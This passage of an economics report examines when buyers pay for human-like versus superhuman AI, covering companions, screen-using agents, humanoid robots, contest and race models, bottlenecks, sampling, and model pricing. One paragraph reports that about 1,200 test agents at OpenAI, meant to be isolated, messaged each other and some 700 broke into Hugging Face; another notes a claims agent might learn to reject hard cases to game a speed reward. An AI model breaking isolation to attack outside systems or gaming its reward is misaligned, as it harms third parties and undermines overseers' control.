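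Revenue is far less impressive. The market-research firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that companion apps would take about $120 million that year through the Apple and Google app stores. The estimate excludes subscriptions bought on websites. But even if Character.AI had earned the entire $120 million, it would have made only about a fiftieth of a cent per query. With so little income per query, a developer needs a model that is cheap to run much more than a highly intelligent one.

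Some customers prefer a familiar manner to greater ability. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which was more capable by most measures. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, which led OpenAI to give paying subscribers the old model back within days. When OpenAI later announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand, since most users weren't paying and so couldn't choose it, but the group is still tiny.

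Fang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI tested whether a more human design makes people use a chatbot more or grow attached to it. They randomly assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and also to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those using text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, those with the neutral voice 5.56 and those with the engaging voice 6.16. Most of the increase came with speech of any kind, and listening to an answer takes longer than reading it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, reports that participants were also paid $100 each, so the minutes they spent are weak evidence of what customers would pay for.

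After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely than people with text, by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so loneliness may just as easily have caused heavy use as resulted from it. Average loneliness fell during the trial, but every group had a chatbot, so the change might just have been seasonal.

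The trial also offers the best case against human-like companions. Users disclosed more personal information and had more emotional conversations in text, the least human of the three modes, than with either voice. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing is more private, and that readers can imagine whatever voice suits them. Naam's point that people want only the semblance of sentience may overstate how human even a companion needs to seem, since some customers apparently imagine much of the semblance themselves.

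Businesses hope a friendly manner will make customers trust their software. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment that varied a chatbot's design features and how sociably it talked, with 2,400 participants in several countries. Users rated the most human version 0.39 higher than the least human one on how "humanlike" it was. Their ratings of its intelligence and competence did not change significantly, so a warm manner may not make customers think better of a chatbot's answers. The effects on engagement and trust differed across countries.

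A human-like manner is at least cheap to add. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight combinations of photo, name and writing style for a chatbot that supports decisions. With a human photo and name, the chatbot seemed clearly more human when its writing was human-like than when it was machine-like. A design with a human photo and name but machine-like writing seemed no more human than one that was machine-like throughout. The eight designs explained only 1.6 per cent of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed to people. The rest presumably came partly from differences among the people themselves.

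Customer service is often cheaper without a conversation. A customer who wants a refund would usually rather press a button than discuss it with an agent, however charming, and the button costs the company almost nothing. Conversation is worth more when the customer can't say exactly what is wrong. Similarly, a conversational tutor is more useful to a pupil who is confused or about to give up, while a motivated pupil may do just as well with a plain program that sets exercises and marks them at once.

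### Software that expects a person at the screen

Office software has buttons, menus and forms because its makers expected a person to use it. An AI agent can use them too. The computer sends the model a picture of the screen, the model returns an action such as a click or some typing, and this repeats until the task is finished. The employer doesn't have to replace any software or ask its supplier for help. For this purpose, the agent has to be human-like only in how it uses software, and it doesn't need to be charming.

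The alternative is a direct connection, through which programs exchange data without a screen. This is usually faster and gives the agent fewer chances to make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entering a record on the screen takes 30 actions and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. It will then complete only about 55 per cent of records without a mistake, though it may notice and correct some of its errors. Suppose also that each record costs 60 cents through the screen and 2 cents through a direct connection, which costs $29,000 to build. The connection pays for itself after 50,000 records, so it is worth building for an insurer with a million claims but not for a firm with two thousand.

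Coding agents will shift this balance. If they cut the cost of the connection to $2,900, it pays for itself after 5,000 records, and far fewer firms have a reason to use a machine that imitates a person at a keyboard. Screen use should last longest where the buyer can't change the software, as with a supplier's website or an old program that is too risky to modify.

### Homes and factories that suit a human body

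The case for humanoid robots is much the same, since stairs and door handles, like software menus, were designed for people. A robot with roughly human height, reach and hands could use the tools and rooms that people already have. Developers can also train it on recordings of people at work more easily than they could train a machine with a very different body.

However, the machines that have saved the most housework look nothing like a housekeeper. A dishwasher cleans by spraying hot water inside a closed box, which no person could do, and it is cheap because it does only that.

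The choice depends mainly on how many different tasks the buyer has. In another invented example, a humanoid costs $90,000 and can work 4,000 hours a year, while a specialised machine costs $25,000 but can do only one task. If a single task fills all 4,000 hours, the specialised machine is much cheaper. If ten short tasks at different times of day fill those hours, the buyer needs either one humanoid or ten specialised machines, which cost $250,000. The humanoid becomes cheaper at four tasks, on the optimistic assumption that it does each one as well as a specialised machine.

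Warehouse owners control the floor and can rearrange it around the robots. Amazon's robots, which passed a million in 2025, are mostly wheeled carriers and mechanical arms. Wheels are cheaper than legs, and a wheeled robot is less likely to fall over when something fails. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot with two arms has most of the benefits of a human shape.

A home involves dozens of short chores, and its owner won't rebuild the kitchen to suit a robot. A human-shaped robot can save the buyer from altering the house, but it still needs the skill to do each chore. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a $20,000 household humanoid, it planned to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned.

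### Suleyman's case against machines that seem conscious

Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants companies to refuse some of the demand for AI that seems human. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025), he warned of "seemingly conscious AI", which imitates consciousness well enough to convince people, whether or not it is conscious. He expects some users to be so convinced that they campaign for AI rights and even citizenship, which he considers dangerous. In a later Japan Times article, *The conscious AI is coming* (2025), he called the debate over whether AI can truly be conscious a distraction, because the illusion is what matters in the near term.

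As a remedy, Suleyman asks for AI that "maximizes utility while minimizing markers of consciousness" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He says it should always present itself as an AI and should not claim to feel shame or jealousy, to suffer, or to want a life of its own. This rule would allow a patient tutor or a polite claims agent, but not a companion that says it missed its user.

The experiment on 2,400 people gives him limited support. The more human design made the chatbot seem more humanlike but didn't significantly affect whether people thought the chatbot was conscious. So a friendly tone alone may not produce the belief he fears. But months with a companion that remembers its user and claims to have feelings could have a much stronger effect than a short trial.

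Other researchers think it matters whether AI systems are really conscious. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there is "a realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies have a responsibility to prepare for it. If they are right, a company that trains its models never to mention feelings may be suppressing evidence that it ought to examine. Suleyman could answer that a model trained on human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has them, so its statements aren't good evidence. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that the systems lack feelings. If they do have feelings, his rule would make the public less likely to be concerned.

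If only one company adopts the rule, it may lose its most attached customers to competitors that don't, and the protests over GPT-4o suggest how strongly those customers feel. A regulation that binds every company in a market removes that disadvantage.

### China's rules

China now has such a regulation, though it mainly addresses dependence rather than AI rights. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The measures took effect on 15 July. *China's new AI rules*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes worries about emotional dependence, manipulation and psychological harm, particularly among minors and older adults.

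China's rules on humanized AI services require providers to give users a convenient way to leave a conversation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules also limit how the models behave and make providers liable if they don't comply. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the final version is much narrower than the December 2025 draft. It covers services that offer sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools.

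If that reading is correct, the measures raise the cost of making machines human-like in one particular way, without limiting how capable they can be. A Chinese insurer can still replace its clerks with highly capable agents, while a company that sells a virtual girlfriend takes on new duties and legal risks. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents as the rules approached. Both companies could have afforded to comply, so the agents probably earned too little to justify the liability, although large Chinese companies also have other reasons to stay on good terms with their regulators.

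## When performance beyond the human level earns more

Buyers' demand for capability, as distinct from human likeness, depends on the work. Once a machine can settle routine insurance claims well, further improvement adds little value. But a law firm whose agent is only as good as its opponent's might pay a great deal for one that is slightly better.

A third kind of work, besides capped tasks and contests, is *discovery*, which means finding something nobody knew. The table compares the three using invented numbers. The capped task pays 100 for any adequate result. The contest has a prize of 100 and a rival as able as a competent person, and it strongly favours the abler side. The discovery is worth 1,000 but requires an ability of at least 1.5.

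| Ability (competent person = 1) | Capped task | Contest | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 100 | 62 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 97 | 1,000 |

One occupation can include all of these. A lawyer who drafts a standard lease is doing a capped task, and the same lawyer arguing in court the next day is in a contest. A developer therefore can't find the demand for extra ability from a list of jobs.

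### What a small lead is worth

Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbyists who spend money to win a political favour. It works just as well with ability in place of money. A contestant of ability *a* beats a rival of ability *b* with probability

*a*ʳ / (*a*ʳ + *b*ʳ)

where *r* measures how decisive ability is. If *r* is 0, the contest is a coin toss. If *r* is very large, the abler side almost always wins.

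Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, so each can expect 50. One then improves by 10 per cent. If *r* is 1, its chance of winning rises to 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 per cent, and the improvement is worth about 2.4. If *r* is 5, its chance rises to 1.61/2.61, or 61.7 per cent, and the same improvement is worth about 11.7.

If the rival makes the same improvement, both are back at 50 and both have paid for it. Suppose the better machine costs 5. When *r* is 5, a contestant can expect the following after paying for any upgrade:

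| | Rival keeps the old machine | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machine | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| Upgrade | 56.7 | 45.0 |

Each side does better by upgrading, whatever its rival does, so both upgrade and each ends up with 45 instead of 50. The seller of the machines collects 10. If *r* were 1, the gain of 2.4 would not cover the cost, so neither side would buy.

The human level makes no difference to this calculation. Two rivals whose machines are far better than any person have just as much reason to want a further 10 per cent improvement as two rivals who rely on people. Demand weakens only when one side is far ahead. With *r* at 5 and twice the rival's ability, a contestant already wins 97 per cent of the time, and improving by another 10 per cent adds only about 1.1 percentage points. Trading and cyber operations are contests, and some of the buyers are rich enough to keep upgrading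 for a long time.

In a contest, a developer that sells the same model to both sides gives neither an edge. Each buyer would pay most for a model its rival cannot have, but a developer that has spent heavily on training usually wants as many customers as possible.

### Superstars and tournaments

Extra ability can also earn a lot when customers are not competing with one another. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen asked why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. One reason he gave is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since hearing several mediocre singers doesn't add up to hearing one brilliant performance. The other is that recordings and broadcasts let the best singer reach millions of listeners for little more than it costs to reach a few. Most listeners then choose the best singer, who earns far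 more than singers with only slightly less talent.

An AI model meets the condition about reach fairly well, because its developer can serve any number of customers with the same training. But each answer adds an inference cost, so a cheaper, slightly worse model has a better chance of surviving than a slightly worse recording does. Whether lesser ability is a poor substitute depends on the task. Patients with a rare disease would probably pay well for a model that is right a little more often, while customers with a capped task can use the cheapest adequate model.

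In the same year, Rosen and Edward Lazear published a theory of tournaments, in which an employer pays people according to rank instead of output. Promotion to a single senior post is the usual example. Each worker's result depends on both effort and luck. Workers try harder until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra chance of winning it brings, multiplied by the gap between the winner's and loser's pay. When luck matters more, extra effort is less likely to change the ranking, so workers put in less.

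The gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs matters just as much to a buyer of AI. Suppose the contest above still pays 100 in total, but the winner receives 60 and the loser 40. With *r* at 5, a 10 per cent improvement is then worth only 2.3 instead of 11.7. Two shops that would split the local trade almost evenly anyway therefore have much less reason to buy the best available machine than two companies bidding for one contract.

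### A race for general AI

Developers may themselves be racing to build general AI first. Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled such a race in 2019, and Naudé described the model for general readers in an article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht. In the basic version, teams compete for a single prize worth 1, and every team pays for its research whether it wins or loses.

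A team that invests *x* against a rival that invests *y* wins with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*). Here *a* is the best chance that the team's technology gives it, and *b* is the difficulty of the research. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, this is Tullock's formula with *r* = 1. Otherwise, both teams may fail.

Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team maximises its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. If each unit of investment costs *c*, a team with no rivals breaks even when it invests *a/c* − *b*, which they call the team's competition coefficient. They prove that only the team with the highest coefficient enters, because it invests so much that any weaker team would expect a loss.

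Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is 10 and *c* is 0.01 for both teams, while *a* is 0.5 for the leader and 0.4 for the follower. The leader's coefficient is then 40 and the follower's is 30. The table shows the outcome in this case and after three changes that Naudé and Dimitri consider.

| Version of the race | Leader invests | Follower invests | Chance that someone builds general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
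| One prize, both teams want to win | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Leader wants profit instead | 8 | 22 | 32% |
| Lesser prize added | 60 | 0 | 43% |
| 50% tax on the prize | 15 | 0 | 30% |

A leader that wants profit invests less, which gives the follower room to enter. The follower outspends the leader because it is content to break even. The race then has more competitors but less total investment. A tax lowers investment by reducing the prize, and in this example a tax of 80 per cent would end the race. Naudé and Dimitri suggest a tax that rises with how dangerous the AI is, to give developers a reason to make it safe.

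The lesser prize is for something short of general AI. In the table it is worth 0.4, and adding it raises both teams' coefficients by 20. Naudé and Dimitri propose that governments offer such a prize by agreeing to buy the less powerful system. Naudé argues that this would make competition less intense and encourage teams to cooperate. In the model, however, which doesn't include cooperation, the leader invests more and general AI becomes more likely. Paying the loser in Lazear and Rosen's model weakens the incentive to try because it narrows the gap between winning and losing. Here a team has to invest to have any chance of the lesser prize, so the prize adds to the reward for investing. A government that wanted to slow the race should therefore be wary of this proposal, and Naudé and Dimitri say that an intermediate prize makes public control more urgent.

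Naudé wrote at the time that "very few, if any, groups" were investing in what he called super-AI. This is no longer true, but the number of serious competitors is still small, as he and Dimitri expected. The basic model is less accurate on the details, since several unequal companies are investing heavily at once. This may be partly because some of them want profit more than victory. Another likely reason is that the teams in the model know who is strongest, whereas real companies can each believe that they are.

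### Discovery

General AI would be a valuable discovery, and it might make many more. A material that carries electricity without loss at room temperature would be worth a fortune, but no employer pays staff to make it, because nobody knows how. What such a discovery could earn is therefore not limited by the total wages paid to human workers. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* notes that several leading developers explicitly aim to use AI for science.

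An AI whose ability falls just short of what a discovery needs may earn nothing, as in the opening table. In AI research, it may have to surpass the best human. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that where computing power for experiments is scarce, a laboratory should run copies of an AI researcher only if its ideas are better than the best human's.

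Investors face the risk that a valuable discovery may not make its owner rich. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. Two per cent of a very large sum can still repay the research, but selling a known service at a known price is much less risky. Discoveries also need testing, and even a promising drug that a model designs in an afternoon must go through years of clinical trials.

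### Bottlenecks

The wait for clinical trials is an example of a more general obstacle. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure in cold weather caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break up after launch in 1986. In his model, a product requires several steps, and its expected value depends on the qualities of all the steps multiplied together.

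Suppose a product needs ten steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time. All ten succeed only 60 per cent of the time. A perfect machine for one step would raise this to 63 per cent. But if the other nine steps were already perfect, the same machine would raise the success rate from 95 to 100 per cent. Improving one step is worth more when the other steps are more reliable, which Kremer used to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together. It also suggests that the best-run companies will pay the most for the best machines.

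*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces a whole family of "weak-link" models to Kremer's paper and to later work by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the idea to automation. They combine the outputs of all the tasks, *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, into total output *Y*:

*Y* = (Σ *yᵢ*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. When σ is below 1, total output cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if machines do unlimited amounts of everything else.

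If a producer's total output depends on ten equally important tasks, doubling the output of one raises the total by 3.6 per cent, and making it unlimited raises the total by only 4.6 per cent. Unlimited output on nine of the ten makes the total only 2.7 times as large, unless the people who did those nine move to the tenth. Doubling all ten doubles the total. A machine that is superhuman at one task is therefore worth little to a producer, while one that is moderately better at all of them may be worth a great deal.

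Computers suggest that large gains in performance don't always earn a larger share of income. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income paid for computers rose from roughly 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Sellers of computing may still have earned more, since 3 per cent of a much larger economy can be more money than 4.3 per cent of a smaller one.

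Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity would have grown 87 per cent less by 2023. This suggests that growth depended more on giving machines new tasks than on making them better at old ones. But the estimate relies on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated and when. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

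In the model's projections, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy comes to resemble the computer industry, growth instead explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode even while bottlenecks remain, if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues instead that human verification will be the lasting bottleneck. Even if AI did 99 per cent of the work, people would still have to check it, and their capacity to do so is limited. This argument seems most convincing for work such as medical advice or company strategy, where mistakes may take years to show, and less convincing for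 mathematics, where a proof checker can do much of the checking.

Recent models seem to have weak links too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a test by Kelly Hong, published in November 2026, of six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its index of general capabilities. A model can evidently score high overall and still fall short at an ordinary job. For such a model, the most valuable improvement may be to reach human level at whatever it still does badly.

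Contests can restore some of the value lost to bottlenecks. If doubling one task out of ten makes a company 3.6 per cent better overall, that gain is worth about 4.5 in a contest with a prize of 100 and *r* of 5. An attacker can gain even more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm. Someone may be able to disrupt a bank by being superhuman only at finding flaws in its software, even though running the bank requires hundreds of things to go right.

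### A model that stops at the human level

Forecasts of AI investment can leave out superhuman ability. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models a world economy in which an imaginary planner divides computing power between training AI and running it. More training increases the share of human tasks that AI can do, and the model assumes that this share eventually reaches 100 per cent. Running the AI supplies digital workers for those tasks.

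In the model, more training has no use once AI can do every human task, so the computing power devoted to training falls to zero and the planner uses its computing power to run more AI workers. Epoch AI concedes in its documentation that there may be valuable tasks beyond human ability, for which training would still be worthwhile, and warns that the model is likely to predict poorly around and after full automation.

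The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), sets out the simplifications that produce this ceiling. A single planner makes every decision, so no company has to outdo a rival. The list of tasks is fixed, and technologies other than AI and its hardware don't improve, so AI can't earn anything by discovering a new drug or material. Without competition or discovery, AI can earn only by doing work that people already do, so the model is not evidence that superhuman ability would be worthless.

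Epoch's simulations are better evidence that investors don't need to believe in a market for superhuman ability. In them, investment in computing can exceed a tenth of world output, and human tasks are the only reason for it. Epoch warns against taking such figures as precise predictions. But even a small fraction of that sum would pay for a lot of training, and the resulting models may be better than people at some things, whether or not anyone asked for that.

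## What extra ability costs: larger models or more copies

A developer can get extra ability by training a larger model or by training one of the same size for longer. A buyer can let an existing model compute for longer before it answers, or run several copies of a cheap one and keep the best result. The cheapest option depends on how many people will use the model and how easily they can check its work.

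### Fixed and running costs

Training is a fixed cost, while inference costs money with every answer. Extra training is therefore worth most in a model that people will use very often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $500 million of extra training saves 10 cents a task because the model needs fewer attempts. The developer recovers the money after five billion tasks. If customers move to a newer model after six months, the model must handle about 27 million tasks a day to reach that total.

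Six months is realistic. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which covers the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, reports that over 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), and the last row is Tom's Hardware's estimate.

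| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Running models for customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

After paying to run the models, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing costs reduce that to 66 cents. A shortage of computing capacity probably held down the cost of serving customers, so the margin may not last. But the table shows why a superhuman model for one small market is a poor business unless that market pays extraordinarily well.

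Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that a typical model will use about as much computing power for inference over its lifetime as for training. A rough balance makes sense because a developer that expects inference to cost far more than training can train a smaller model for longer, which makes each answer cheaper.

OpenAI moved in this direction in 2025. GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February, cost $75 per million input *tokens* (the short pieces of text that developers charge for) and $150 per million output tokens. GPT-5 followed in August at $1.25 and $10. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, because extra training in reasoning improved a smaller model at lower cost than making it larger would have.

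### Several attempts at one task

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time, five attempts give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. The second attempt adds 21 percentage points and the fifth only 7.

The buyer gets the full benefit only if someone can tell which attempt is right and the copies don't all fail on the same tasks. The table shows how the 83 per cent changes when these conditions don't hold.

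| Five attempts, each right 30% of the time | Chance of ending with a right answer |
|---|---|
| A perfect test picks the winner | 83% |
| The test also passes a tenth of wrong answers | 73% |
| Perfect test, but the model can never do half the tasks | 49% |
| The buyer picks an attempt at random | 30% |
| The copies vote, and every wrong attempt gives the same answer | 16% |

In the second case, the buyer takes the first answer that passes the test. Even unlimited attempts would give a right answer only 81 per cent of the time, so a better test would help more than further copies. In the third, the model can do only half the tasks and succeeds at those 60 per cent of the time. Its average is still 30 per cent, but no number of attempts can raise the result above 50 per cent. Voting works well when wrong answers differ, but is worse than choosing at random when they agree, as in the last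 case.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a fairly cheap model real faults to fix in open-source programs, whose tests showed whether a repair worked. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250, while the best system then available fixed 43 per cent with one. So many copies of a cheap model could beat a single copy of a better one. But the copies were evidently failing on the same faults, because if each attempt had had an independent 15.9 per cent chance of fixing any given fault, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97 per cent of them. On tasks without an automatic test, where an answer had to be chosen by voting or similar methods, results stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

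The cost of checking each attempt often determines which approach is cheaper. Suppose a small model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while a large one costs $6 and succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If a buyer stops at the first success or after five failures, the small model needs 2.8 attempts on average. With an automatic test that costs 2 cents, the small model is cheaper, at $2.83 a task against $6.02 for the large one. If a lawyer has to read each attempt for $10, the small model costs about $30.50 a task and the large one $16. The large model is cheaper once a check costs more than about $1.80.

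The more human attention costs, the more a buyer should pay for a model that is right the first time. This creates demand for more capable models even in capped tasks.

### Copies and teams

Copies can also divide a large job between them, as employees do. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, modelled how a company made up of such copies would compete with people. In their main example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores *a* and *b*:

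competence = 2 / (1/*a* + 1/*b*)

Competence stays low if the score on either task is low. A coder alone has a competence of 1.8, as does a writer alone. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

An AI that scores 3 at both has a competence of 3, so it beats each of these people in an individual test. But a thousand copies still average 3 and 3, because they are all weak in the same places, and the mixed human team still beats them. Imas and colleagues call the team's advantage *mosaic intelligence*. Tests that score each worker alone, as AI benchmarks usually do, do not measure it.

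Being more competent protects the human team only partly, because the AI's owner can make more copies, while skilled people are scarce. In the paper's example, running one copy costs 1. An AI that only matches the average person leaves everyone employed but cuts specialists' pay from 4.15 to 2.90, because the extra output lowers prices. If the AI scores above 9 at both tasks but coordinates no better than people do, specialists' pay falls to 0.39.

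A developer could avoid the shared weakness by training one version of its model to code and another to write. Under the formula, that mixture would have an advantage, just as a mixed group of people does. A buyer could also combine models from different companies, though these may have similar weaknesses if their developers trained them on much the same public text.

The model also explains when a company of copies should be large. Each extra worker lets the firm divide the work more finely but adds to the effort of coordination. If *c* measures how well the workers coordinate, output per worker in the example is highest at a size of

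1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

The human specialists have a *c* of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. With a *c* of 0.95 it would have 34, and with a *c* of 1 or more, a larger firm is always more productive. More competent workers each produce more but don't change the best size. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", and they present these results as scenarios, not forecasts.

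Copies of one model have some advantages in coordination, because they can share all their working files without summarising them and have no careers to protect. So far they have used these advantages poorly. Imas and colleagues cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks, and others in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 per cent worse. They also report that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. This is plausible, because one agent can build on its own earlier steps, while separate copies must start again or read one another's notes.

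In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to isolate exchanged 70,000 messages based on false beliefs about how the test was graded. Some 700 of them broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The agents cooperated, but not on their assigned task. Identical agents are presumably less likely to correct one another's mistakes, since whatever persuades one will tend to persuade the rest.

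### Imitation and checkable rewards

Training affects both how closely a model resembles people and how capable it can become. Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of human writing. The best prediction is whatever a person would have written, so the model learns facts along with human manners and mistakes. This is why a short instruction was enough to make GPT-4.5 pass for a person. Such a model can know about more subjects than any one person, because it was trained on more text than anyone has read, but this training doesn't directly reward solving a problem better than the people who wrote about it.

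Training on a reward that can be checked has no such ceiling. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict strong players' moves. Its successor, AlphaZero (2017), started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It played against itself, at first with random moves, and training reinforced the choices that led to wins. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the best programs of the time, after about four hours of training. This took a lot of computing power, as DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games in nine hours.

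David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of *reinforcement learning* (training by reward), drew a broader conclusion from it in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that developers were running out of useful human data in mathematics, programming and science, and that the most valuable discoveries lay outside such data. An agent trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have explained the world with Newton's mechanics, however well it imitated its teachers. Human graders also limit a model, because it cannot earn a reward for an idea they fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton therefore wanted agents to learn from measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a pupil's exam results. Their leading example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

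Learning from consequences is difficult because most are slow, costly or easy to misread. AlphaZero found out within seconds who had won, while a tutor may wait months for exam results that also depend on the pupil's sleep and school. A claims agent rewarded for closing cases quickly may learn to reject the complicated ones. Silver and Sutton suggested adjusting the reward as users report what they think of the results, but that brings back some of the human judgement they wanted to avoid. Simulated workplaces like those Mechanize sells are meant to get quick rewards from office work.

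Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) raised a different doubt in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared language models before and after training with checkable rewards. The trained models were right more often on the first attempt. But when both versions had many attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that the training mainly reduced the number of attempts the models needed to find answers they could already reach. That is still worth paying for, because the developer pays for training once and every customer then saves on repeated attempts, but it isn't the same as surpassing human knowledge. AlphaZero shows that a reward can do more, because it had no human play to start from. It is less certain how far that applies to language models, and Yue and colleagues tested models much weaker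 than those of late 2026.

Superhuman ability should therefore appear first where results are easy to check, as in games, mathematics and code. These may not be the largest markets. Few people will pay for a better Go player, and universities employ most research mathematicians on modest salaries. Far more money goes to management, medicine and childcare, where good results are hard to measure. Software is an exception, because developers can test it automatically and sell it to almost every company. It is also an important source of Anthropic's growth, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

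### What developers charge

The leading developers sell their models in tiers. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in June 2026 in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna. In the announcement that Willison quotes, the largest cost five times as much per token as the smallest. OpenAI later added a more expensive tier, Astra, and Anthropic sells Fable as a tier above Opus. The prices below come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) for the September models, and from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) for the November models. "Stored" input is the earlier part of a conversation, which an agent must reread at every step.

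| Model | New input | Stored input | Output | Invented coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | $10 | $1.00 | $50 | $1.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $0.25 | $50 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $0.47 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.75 |

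The first three prices are per million tokens. The last column shows the price of a task with 970,000 tokens of stored input, 20,000 of new input and 10,000 of output. A customer could run that task seven times on GPT-6.1 Sol for the price of one run on GPT-6 Astra.

The cheaper models that offered this saving were only slightly worse, and the gap didn't last. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra in his own use, and considered Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier at more than twice the price for new input and output. According to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol scores half a point below GPT-6 Astra on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. Fable 5.2 then retook the lead from Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own tests, scoring 69.9 per cent against 62.3 on one for software engineering. Customers who wait a few months can usually get the earlier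 top model's performance from a cheaper tier.

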